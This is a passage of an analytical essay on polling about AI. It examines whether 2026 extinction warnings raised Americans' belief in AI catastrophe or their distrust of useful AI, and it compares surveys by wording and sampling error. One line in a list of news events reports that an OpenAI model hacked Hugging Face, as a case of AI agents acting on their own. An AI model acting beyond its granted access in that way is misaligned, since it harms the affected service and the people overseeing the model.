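The most detailed of the September polls is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked to choose among four statements about what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two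 statements or had no opinion. Even the demand to stop applies only to powerful systems, and only until their safety can be evaluated, so it isn't a demand to end AI.

After three weeks of news about AI that might kill everyone by itself, 52% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. This is only modest evidence against the distraction hypothesis, that attention to rogue AI drives out other worries. Harm that people do with AI includes future biological weapons as well as today's fraud and deepfakes, and there is no earlier answer to compare the result with.

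About 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but many people still thought the leaders' warnings were sincere. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

### Did belief in extinction rise?

SmarterArticles concludes that "the belief rose on cue". It compares the 63% in the Politico poll with an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But the two polls asked different questions, and other surveys show how much that matters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In April 2023,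 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race.

| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | One of the two most concerned answers about AI ending the human race | 46% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May and June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
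| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | Risk "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Politico's 63% can't soundly be compared with Yahoo's 53%, because it includes people who saw only a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 15% might call that a moderate risk but wouldn't call extinction likely, so we'd expect Politico's figure to be higher even if nobody had changed their mind. Counting only people who saw a significant risk or worse lowers the Politico figure to 37% and turns an apparent 10-point rise in belief into an apparent 16-point fall, but that comparison isn't sound either.

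The two polls that asked about the likelihood of extinction, both taken before the warnings, are 26 points apart. Differences in wording, answer options and samples seem a more likely explanation for most of the gap than a halving of belief in extinction between October and June. Any of these differences could produce a false rise of 10 points.

YouGov has a better comparison because it tracked the same concern over time. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in mid-September 2026. The 19-point rise among liberals took place over three years in which ChatGPT became an everyday product and extinction was in the news several times, and nobody knows how much of it came in the last week or so.

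The figure for conservatives may have stayed the same because people followed politicians' views, and Trump's dismissals offset the warnings' effect on his supporters. The other polls support this only weakly. In the Politico poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call human destruction almost certain. They differed more on a pause, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters favored.

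A similar partisan gap existed months before the warnings. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March release in the same series, found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. The questions differ, but if the parties had moved sharply apart in September, we would expect a larger difference between the two gaps.

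The warnings probably raised belief in the danger, since the headlines did in two of the Zurich experiments, but we can't tell from the polls by how much.

### The same question in March and September

Quinnipiac asked both before and after the warnings whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. This is the most telling comparison available, because the wording and the pollster were the same each time. It is also a fairly good test of spillover, since "day-to-day" leads people to think of chatbots, search engines and software at work rather than superintelligence.

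| Effect expected in daily life | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 11% | 13% |

The spillover hypothesis predicts that the first row should rise, but it fell by 2 points. Quinnipiac correctly calls this "little changed", since the fall is well within sampling error. It interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from March 19 to 23, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error on the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 2.7. Rounding both percentages to whole numbers could shift this interval by as much as a point.

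A pair of polls like this can't reliably detect small changes. Before the results were known, the polls were more likely than not to miss a real rise of 4 points, and a rise would have had to be nearly 7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Because the polls showed a slight fall, they almost certainly didn't miss a rise of 7 points, though they could have missed one of 3 points.

Three percentage points represents about 8 million American adults. Not all adults heard the warnings, and the view count on Coxon's post overstates how many Americans saw it, because it includes repeat views and many viewers outside the United States. If 60% of adults heard the warnings, a national rise of 3 points would mean an average rise of 5 points among those people. On a question that splits the public roughly in half, 5 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation. Bingaman and colleagues measured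 a drop in support for AI of that size after a one-sentence warning, but couldn't distinguish it from zero. The September polls are therefore consistent with a small effect, but hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's prediction that "everybody hates AI" once people hear enough frightening talk.

The comparison would be misleading if opposite shifts in opinion cancelled out in the national average. If distrust rose by 6 points among Democrats and fell by 6 points among an equal number of Republicans who agreed with Trump that the warnings were a hoax, the average would not change. Quinnipiac could check for this by comparing its March and September results by party.

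The title of YouGov's September article describes concerns as "rising quickly", and in Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked growing worry to that week's warnings. The September article may be compatible with Quinnipiac's findings despite the apparent contradiction, because a person can decide that AI's risks are more serious than she thought without expecting more trouble from it in her own daily life. The first YouGov article also reports that many Americans expected big benefits from AI. The containment hypothesis predicts that concern about the risks would rise while expectations for daily life stayed the same. The evidence for this pattern comes from two pollsters with different questions and methods, and it would be much stronger if one of them had found both results in the same sample.

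### What else happened between the polls

Six months passed between Quinnipiac's two polls, and the warnings took up only the last three weeks or so. Americans also heard a good deal of other news about AI during that time:

- An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which Scribner counts among several recent cases of AI agents acting on their own.
- Employees of AI companies signed their July letter about safety.
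- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September that they would propose a ban on superintelligence and a pause on frontier development. They formally presented the bill on 23 September.
- Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and his main competitors endorsed it.
- Trump repeatedly dismissed the danger and argued that the United States had to win the race for AI.
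- Candidates in the November elections campaigned on data centers.

Quinnipiac introduced its results with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could equally refer to the hacking or the resignation. Nobody can say how many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival felt that way because of Coxon and Hubinger.

Most of these other events, such as the hacking and the fights over data centers, should have made people more negative about AI. If they did, the warnings must have had an even smaller effect than the total change on the daily-life question, which was close to zero. Quinnipiac's figures could hide a large effect of the warnings only if something else improved people's opinion of AI by about the same amount.

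Trump's reassurances are one possible explanation. Growing familiarity is another, since people who use AI more may come to like it better. The share of Americans who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. But over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, so familiarity wasn't enough to keep opinion from worsening then. It may have started to help in the summer of 2026, but there is no particular reason to think so.

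Opinion had earlier been souring by about one point a month, which would have brought the figure to 61% by late September if it had continued. The souring stopped either before the warnings or in spite of them, and we can't tell which without a poll from July or August.

A pollster who happened to be interviewing people in the second week of September could make an even better comparison, between the people she reached on 6 and 7 September and those she reached on 9 and 10 September. Both groups would have answered the same questions in the same survey, and very little would separate them except the warnings. People who answer the phone on a Sunday may differ from those who answer on a Wednesday, but weighting can correct for much of that. Large tracking polls would be the best place to find such data, because they interview people every day.

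### Did anything last?

By October other stories had replaced the warnings on many front pages, but a lasting effect should still have been visible in the polls. On 8 October the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, published the poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In a poll from 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) had found 71% for too fast, 27% for about right and 2% for too slow. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 7 points lower after the warnings than before them. Different pollsters often get different answers to similar questions, so this isn't good evidence that people had become less worried, but it doesn't support the idea that the warnings had turned the country against AI.

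Ortutay and Sanders also report that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told them his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A month after the most widely publicized extinction warning so far, people still rated protecting workers about as highly as keeping AI under control. This fits the addition hypothesis better than the distraction hypothesis. But respondents rated each goal separately, so a shift of attention might not have shown up.

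Two weeks later, 57% of respondents to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) adds that majorities saw risks in AI and fewer people saw benefits. In March, YouGov (2026) had found that 47% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. The two polls asked different questions, so the 10-point difference doesn't establish that opinion worsened.

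YouGov, however, had let people say that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 27% did. Only 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects. If the people in the middle had been forced to choose and had split evenly, about 60% would have given a negative answer and 30% a positive one, which is slightly worse than the October result. An even split is only an assumption, but it shows that leaving out the middle answer could account for the entire apparent rise of 10 points.

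The same caution applies to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. Roser published it on 16 November, but at least two of the surveys appear to predate the warnings. Pew's figures, 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, match a result that SmarterArticles dates to the middle of 2026. Gallup's figure of 9% with a positive view fits a survey from before September, in which 39% thought AI did more harm than good and 52% thought it did equal amounts of both (Gallup, 2026). Americans were already more negative than positive about AI when Coxon resigned.

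SmarterArticles argues that the warnings changed what people believed but not what they did, and sums up the public's response as "Nothing happened". It cites the February march in London, which drew about 300 people, and a March Gallup survey of Americans' worries that didn't include AI, but both predate the September warnings and so can't show how people responded to them. Jain's poll has a more useful measure. In early June, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two. Because voters could name only two issues, asking the question again would show whether the warnings made AI matter more to people and which concerns it replaced.

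## Has distrust of AI grown, and did talk of extinction cause it?

Americans were already wary of AI when Jacob Coxon resigned, so the warnings of September 2026 can't have caused that wariness, though earlier extinction warnings could have. Several pollsters have repeated the same questions since 2021 or 2023, so we can check whether distrust rose after those earlier warnings.

### The answer depends on the starting year

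Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years and then the trend reversed.

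| Answer | Group | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | All adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| | Ages 18–29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | All adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| | Ages 18–29 | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| | Ages 50–64 | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| | Ages 65 and over | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Distrust has grown a lot since 2021, but on Pew's question it hasn't grown since 2023. On Gallup's question, it has fallen by nine points and then risen by eight since 2023. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) also finds Americans significantly more worried than in 2021, but that comparison doesn't show when the worry increased.

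Young adults largely did not share in the two years of improvement. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% to 27% in 2024, then rose 9 points in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Pew's overall figure stayed flat after 2023 mainly because people under 30 grew more concerned while those aged 50 to 64 grew less concerned.

The steepest recent rise is in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. The rise on the question about daily life was about as large. Over roughly the same period, Pew's figure rose by only 2 points, which is within sampling error. The answer options probably explain much of the difference, because Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026, and Quinnipiac doesn't. The share with no opinion in Quinnipiac's poll also fell,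 from 15% to 9% on education and from 18% to 11% on daily life. More than half of each rise could therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion rather than from people who used to like AI.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans about AI's effects on their own lives about a week after Quinnipiac's March interviews, and let them answer "neither positive nor negative". It found that 31% answered positive, 28% negative and 28% neither, while 12% were unsure. Quinnipiac's 34% for "more good than harm" is close to YouGov's positive share, but its 55% for "more harm than good" is almost twice YouGov's negative share. Many of those 55% are probably lukewarm about AI and lean toward harm when given only two choices.

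The evidence for 2025 is particularly mixed. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polls from April to August, found Americans increasingly convinced that AI was having a negative impact on the world. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that Americans were slightly more excited than concerned about AI, and that positive feelings had risen a little over the year. A review by the research organization GovAI, *What does the public think about AI*, also found mixed evidence on which way attitudes were moving.

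Attitudes to AI seem to have become more negative in Britain as well. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 2,055 adults from 12 to 15 June 2026, reports such a shift over three years and says people are deliberately limiting their use of AI. Choosing to use AI less is closer to general distrust than giving a pessimistic answer about society. Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than others both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. They were also overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use it, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their distrust. A single survey can't measure a three-year change, though, so the trend depends on older polls or on people's memories.

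### Did distrust follow the warnings?

Pew's one large rise in concern about AI fits the idea that extinction warnings spread distrust. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in a survey on 12–18 December 2022, and 52% in a survey from 31 July to 6 August 2023. Between the two surveys, technology leaders signed the letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The rise was similar at every age, from 13 points among people under 30 to 16 points among those aged 50 and over, as we'd expect if the cause was news that reached people of all ages.

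But ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks when Pew did its December interviews. By the following August, many Americans had tried it or had heard about students using it to cheat and companies hoping to replace staff with it. We can't separate these possible causes using the survey dates alone.

Surveys of awareness of extinction risk give a rough upper limit on how much of the rise in concern talk of extinction could have caused. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* uses answers to open questions to estimate awareness at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. If awareness rose steadily, it grew by 5 to 8 points during the months of Pew's 14-point jump. Even if every newly aware person had switched to "more concerned" for that reason alone, talk of extinction would account for little more than half the jump. The real share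 must be lower, since some of these people were already concerned or became so for other reasons. The limit is loose because the author calls the method rough and because a headline can unsettle someone who later forgets it.

The next two years fit the theory less well. The warnings continued, yet the share of respondents telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024 and that by 2025–2026 opportunity was driving many political decisions. He was writing about public debate and policy, not polls, but if he is right, attitudes improved during or just after the peak and soured after political attention had shifted to opportunity. Huang's theory predicts roughly the opposite order. Its defenders could say that the effect of the 2023 warnings had faded, but they would then need a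 different explanation for the distrust of 2026.

The September warnings came too late to affect these polls. Quinnipiac finished its interviews on 23 March and Pew on 28 June, and Gallup's article was online by 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned. Many Americans also thought months earlier that AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, about the same as in the Associated Press poll in October.

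However, Hinton, Prince Harry and others called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, and that extinction warning may have contributed to the souring. Fear for jobs matches the changes in opinion better. Among employed people, 24% told Quinnipiac in May 2023 that they were very or somewhat concerned AI would make their job obsolete. That share fell to 21% in April 2025 and rose to 30% in March 2026. Gallup's measure of harm also fell and then rose, although the 3-point dip in concern about jobs could be chance.

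Pew's results by age point the same way. The following changes are in percentage points, from 2024 to 2026.

| Age | More concerned than excited | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +16 | +12 |
| 30–49 | +4 | +8 |
| 50–64 | −9 | +3 |
| 65 and over | 0 | +5 |

The four groups are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. That isn't strong evidence, since there are only four groups and something else may have made young people gloomier about both subjects. People aged 50 to 64 also became less concerned about AI while expecting slightly more job losses, so jobs can't be the whole explanation. But if extinction warnings were the cause, we would still need to explain why they turned young people against AI while people their parents' age became less concerned. Young people may find the danger more believable. In April 2023, Rethink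 Priorities (2023) found that older people were less likely to think AI could cause extinction.

### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

If extinction warnings had caused the growth in distrust, fear of losing control of AI should have grown too. Two accounts linked to the Seismic Foundation report different trends in this fear, but neither shows an increase. According to one, concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, write that such concern has been "holding steady" at around 60%.

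The claim of steadiness rests on similar percentages from two separate surveys, which don't establish a trend. The British government published one in 2023, and Seismic ran the other in June 2025 with about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The 60% that Seismic publicized from its own survey is the share of people concerned that AI will replace human relationships, not the share concerned about loss of control. In the same survey, 57% were concerned about mass unemployment (Seismic Foundation, *On the Razor's Edge*, 2025).

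Neither the 67% nor the 36% figure is in that press release, and the questions behind them don't appear to be public. Without the wording, we can't tell whether the apparent fall reflects a change in opinion or in the question, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a trend.

Grouping poll answers differently can produce a fall of this size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that 85% of Americans were concerned about the loss of human oversight, with 31% extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. A writer who counted all three groups one year and only the first two the next would report a fall from 85% to 58%, even if everyone had given the same answer both times. Something like this may have happened to the 67%, but that is a guess.

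Polls that repeated the same question make a real halving unlikely. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* found that Americans worried more about AI's effects on people's lives and society in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. That question was about AI generally, so fear of losing control could still have fallen. But in YouGov's American polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and barely changed among conservatives. Concern has more likely held steady or risen slowly, though the evidence for this is thinner than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest.

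### What people say they distrust

Extinction is not among the main reasons people give, in their own words, for thinking AI is unsafe. In Civiqs' polls, the most common reasons were that AI gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough. The last could include fear of rogue AI, but the first is about chatbots people already use. Pew Research Center (2025) also asked 5,023 adults to describe AI's risks in their own words. Among concerned respondents, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and social connections, the most common theme, though loss of control was also a leading fear.

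Surveys that list possible answers give a similar result. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people substantially more than the other problems he asked about, including superintelligence. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that people's everyday worry about AI was less closely tied to whether they expected extinction than to whether they expected AI to do more harm than good. The researchers noted that the question about harm and good may have captured every kind of complaint at once.

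More people have formed a negative view of AI companies, too. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who said the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% in a year. Most of that increase matches a fall in the share who said they didn't know enough to judge. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, large majorities thought companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers, while smaller majorities thought companies also wanted to advance science and make tasks easier.

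Americans with high incomes are more hopeful about AI. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 60% of those with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38% of all adults. Fear of extinction is unlikely to explain this gap, since extinction would kill rich and poor alike. The gap may instead reflect who people expect to gain from AI. In a survey of more than 1,400 Californians described by Futurism, 59% thought AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, said Californians' concerns include job loss, stagnant wages, loss of privacy and discrimination.

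Parents have their own reasons to distrust AI. In Seismic Foundation's survey, 67% said they would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% would worry about a friendship. The ten-point rise on education in Quinnipiac's polling suggests that AI in schools is another source of distrust, although someone who dislikes AI in classrooms may still welcome it in hospitals.

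Opponents of data centers can blame AI for something they see in their own neighborhood. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists them among the leaders of the 2026 backlash, along with Senator Bernie Sanders and young influencers. A family that fights a new data center behind its children's school may not mind chatbots, so local opposition is a poor measure of general distrust. But the opposition isn't purely local. The AI Policy Institute's poll showed that many voters prefer safeguards to a ban on data centers, so some opponents may care more about the terms on which companies build data centers than about whether they build them.

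Some hostility to AI comes from the belief that it doesn't work, which extinction warnings could hardly have created because they portray AI as dangerously powerful. One contributor to a discussion of *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* summarizes a view common among people who dislike AI as "AI doesn't really work, it's all a big scam". In this view, corporations use AI as an excuse to cut staff and lower quality. This summary is one person's impression. The feelings reported in YouGov's poll also look more like suspicion than terror. When people could choose more than one description of their feelings, 54% said they were cautious and 38% skeptical, but only 23% scared.

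### Could the warnings have worked unnoticed?

Stated reasons are weak evidence about causes, because people often don't know what shaped their opinions. Someone who has heard for three years that AI might kill everyone may come to find the whole subject unpleasant, but if a pollster asks why, she is likely to mention the layoffs she read about that morning. Alex McCoy, an organizer at the political group Humans First, told Transformer that the immediate problems are what people feel now, but added, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films.

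The warnings could also reach people secondhand. In February 2026, Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares, who both warn of extinction, and in September he proposed banning superintelligence. A voter who follows Sanders for his views on billionaires could pick up distrust that began partly with the extinction argument. John Sherman, a former television producer, is a clearer case. He took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's 2023 Time essay, and he now wants the movement to reach parents worried about their children and neighbors worried about data centers. Somebody he persuades might truthfully tell a pollster that she objects to data centers without mentioning extinction.

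Awareness of the extinction risk spread slowly, which gives this argument some support. On the estimates above, it rose by only 3 points between April 2023 and April 2024, the year of the famous statement, and by 9 points afterwards. A warning that took years to spread could have had little effect on the 2024 polls and more on the 2026 polls.

But search data don't show that interest in extinction led to interest in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023 and remained very low otherwise. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot was in the news. Searches for extinction had a smaller peak at the same time, so news about a present harm may have drawn attention to extinction too. The researchers acknowledge that search data are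 volatile, and people can absorb a message without searching for it.

A slow effect is also too easy to fit to the data, because anyone who chooses the delay after seeing the polls can make almost any rise look like the result of a warning. A delay of three months would link the warnings of spring 2023 to Pew's jump that summer, and a delay of three years would link them to Gallup's figures for 2026. The launch of ChatGPT or the layoffs at technology firms could be fitted to the polls in the same way. The most defensible conclusion is that extinction warnings may have added to the distrust of 2023 but are a poor explanation for most of what came later.

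Pew could test the slow version better than anyone else because it surveys a standing panel, and some members have probably answered its question about concern and excitement in several years. If Pew asked them when they first heard that AI might cause human extinction, it could check whether their concern rose more after that date than the concern of members who hadn't heard of the risk. People remember such dates poorly, so it would be better to start asking now and follow the panel over time.

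## Do people tell superintelligence apart from useful AI?

An extinction warning can change people's opinions of superintelligence alone only if they have separate opinions about different kinds of AI. Ruth, the invented respondent who expects superintelligence to end badly but drafts her letters with a chatbot, does, but her neighbor might think of both as one thing called AI. Surveys that ask the same people about several kinds or uses of AI give some idea of how many people make the distinction Ruth does.

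### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The most direct test is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey that the research firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, which supports a ban on superintelligence. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 2,000 American adults read about two kinds of AI and then gave their opinions on developing each. The survey described expert-level AI as pursuing complex goals by itself and matching skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing and treating patients. The other kind, superhuman AI, was much the same as superintelligence.

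| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Don't develop it until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| In between | 22% | 16% |
| Accept development under current conditions | 17% | 16% |

At least 13% of adults must have ruled out superhuman AI without ruling out expert-level AI, so some people tell the two apart. But most people's answers were similar for both. Of the 64% who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, only 18% (about 12% of all adults) were neutral or favorable about expert-level AI.

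The descriptions may also have encouraged people to make the distinction. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. Expert-level AI is also very different from today's useful AI, since a system that can run a company's strategy for years without supervision is closer to what the extinction warnings describe than to a program that reads scans.

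Respondents were more favorable about what AI could achieve. About 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 67% said the same of solving all major scientific challenges, the most popular reason to develop superhuman AI. The two lists offered different benefits, so this gap isn't good evidence that fear of superhuman AI made its benefits look worse. Only competing with other countries appeared on both lists, and it scored almost the same, at 60% and 59%. The superhuman list also included ending aging and death, which not everybody wants.

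In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about 66% of respondents called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The report presents extinction as one of the top reasons people gave against advanced AI, but all six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%. Respondents' ratings differed much more between AI's benefits than between its dangers.

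Bryson Gillette also tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do. Among the highest-scoring quarter, 79% accepted extinction as a reason against superhuman AI, and 91% accepted curing diseases as a reason for expert-level AI. Among the lowest scorers, the figures were 48% and 68%. If a general like or dislike of AI decided every answer, the group that accepted the danger more often should have accepted the benefit less often. Knowledgeable people may find it easier to see both sides. People who knew little may also have chosen "not sure" more often, which would have lowered both of their figures.

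The distinction predates ChatGPT. Zhang (2019) asked Americans separately about high-level machine intelligence and found that they expected it to do more harm than good, though support for developing it was mixed.

### Which jobs would people give to AI?

When people think about particular tasks, they seem to care most about what could go wrong for them personally. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes a survey of 2,500 American adults conducted from 16 to 19 March. Respondents tended to be comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks, such as proofreading and searching online, but less comfortable with it diagnosing illnesses, doing their taxes, managing their money or driving their taxis.

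People distinguish between uses of AI, but not by whether a system could threaten humanity. A diagnostic program still makes them uneasy, even though it can't take over the world. People's doubts about different uses were also somewhat correlated. Those who didn't want AI managing their money or driving their taxi were more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it to analyze intelligence.

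In the same month, Quinnipiac University asked people whether they would rather rely on AI, a human or both to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. About 81% chose both, 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose the AI alone. Yet the same respondents were almost evenly divided on AI in health care generally, with 45% expecting more harm than good and 43% expecting more good than harm.

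These answers must overlap substantially. Only 16% of respondents rejected the AI tool or gave no answer. Even if all of them were among the 45% who expected AI to do net harm to health care, that leaves 29% of respondents, nearly two-thirds of the pessimists, who still wanted AI involved in reading a scan. Fewer people might agree in a real clinic, because the question stipulated that the tool was proven accurate and "both" is an easy answer to choose. But many people who are gloomy about medical AI evidently don't reject a specific, well-tested use of it.

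### Using AI without approving of it

Americans have been using AI more while their opinion of it has worsened or stayed poor. Quinnipiac University found that between April 2025 and March 2026, as pessimism about daily life grew, the share using AI for research rose 14 points. The share using it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share using it to create images rose from 16% to 24%.

Pew's figures show a similar gap. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, while the share more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. The real increase in use may be larger, because the 2024 figure counted anyone who had *ever* used a chatbot, which should have included people who tried one once and gave up.

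In the March survey, CBS News found that a majority of Americans used AI, mostly for their own purposes and not at work. Employers can make people use AI, as Krugman pointed out, but that can't explain most of this use. People apparently found AI worth using despite their doubts. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of adults had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% had used AI without trusting it much.

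Use and approval of AI are related. In YouGov's March poll, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. Civiqs found that the most frequent users had highly positive opinions. Use may have grown without improving the national average because newer users were less enthusiastic than early ones, or because existing users became more critical.

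People who use AI don't necessarily like it very much, either. In Yahoo/YouGov (2025), 85% of people who had used chatbots said they were helpful, but most of them chose "somewhat" over "very". Asked about their experience as a whole, only 40% of users felt mostly positive, while 41% felt equally positive and negative. About as many thought chatbots made them dumber (18%) as smarter (16%).

### How many people must hold both views?

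In that survey, 53% of respondents thought AI likely to destroy humanity, which Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* rightly called "only part of the story". The 85% who found chatbots helpful were a share of users, who made up 58% of the sample, so about 49% of adults (0.85 × 58%) had used a chatbot and found it helpful. This group and the 53% could overlap by as little as 2% of adults. The two figures therefore don't show that most people who fear extinction are happy with their chatbots, since in principle nearly all of them could have been non-users or dissatisfied users.

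The same arithmetic is more useful for some other pairs of answers. If a% of people hold one view and b% hold another, at least (a + b − 100)% must hold both.

| Survey | Wary answer | Other answer | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity: 53% | Has used chatbots and found them helpful: 49% | 2% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival: 73% | Does not expect more harm than good in daily life: 47% | 20% |
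| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Expects more harm than good in daily life: 55% | Would want a proven AI tool involved in reading a scan: 84% | 39% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI: 66% | Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI: 83% | 49% |

The September result is the most relevant to extinction warnings. At least a fifth of adults, and probably more, were concerned about human survival but did not expect AI to do more harm than good in their own lives. This group is more than a quarter of everyone who was concerned. The 49% in the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because a person can think extinction is very unlikely and still accept it as a good reason not to build something.

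A table showing views of medical AI separately for people who fear extinction and people who don't would be better evidence than these minimums. Few such tables seem to have been published, if any. The Bryson Gillette survey already has the data for one, because the same 2,000 people rated both extinction and curing diseases.

### The affect heuristic

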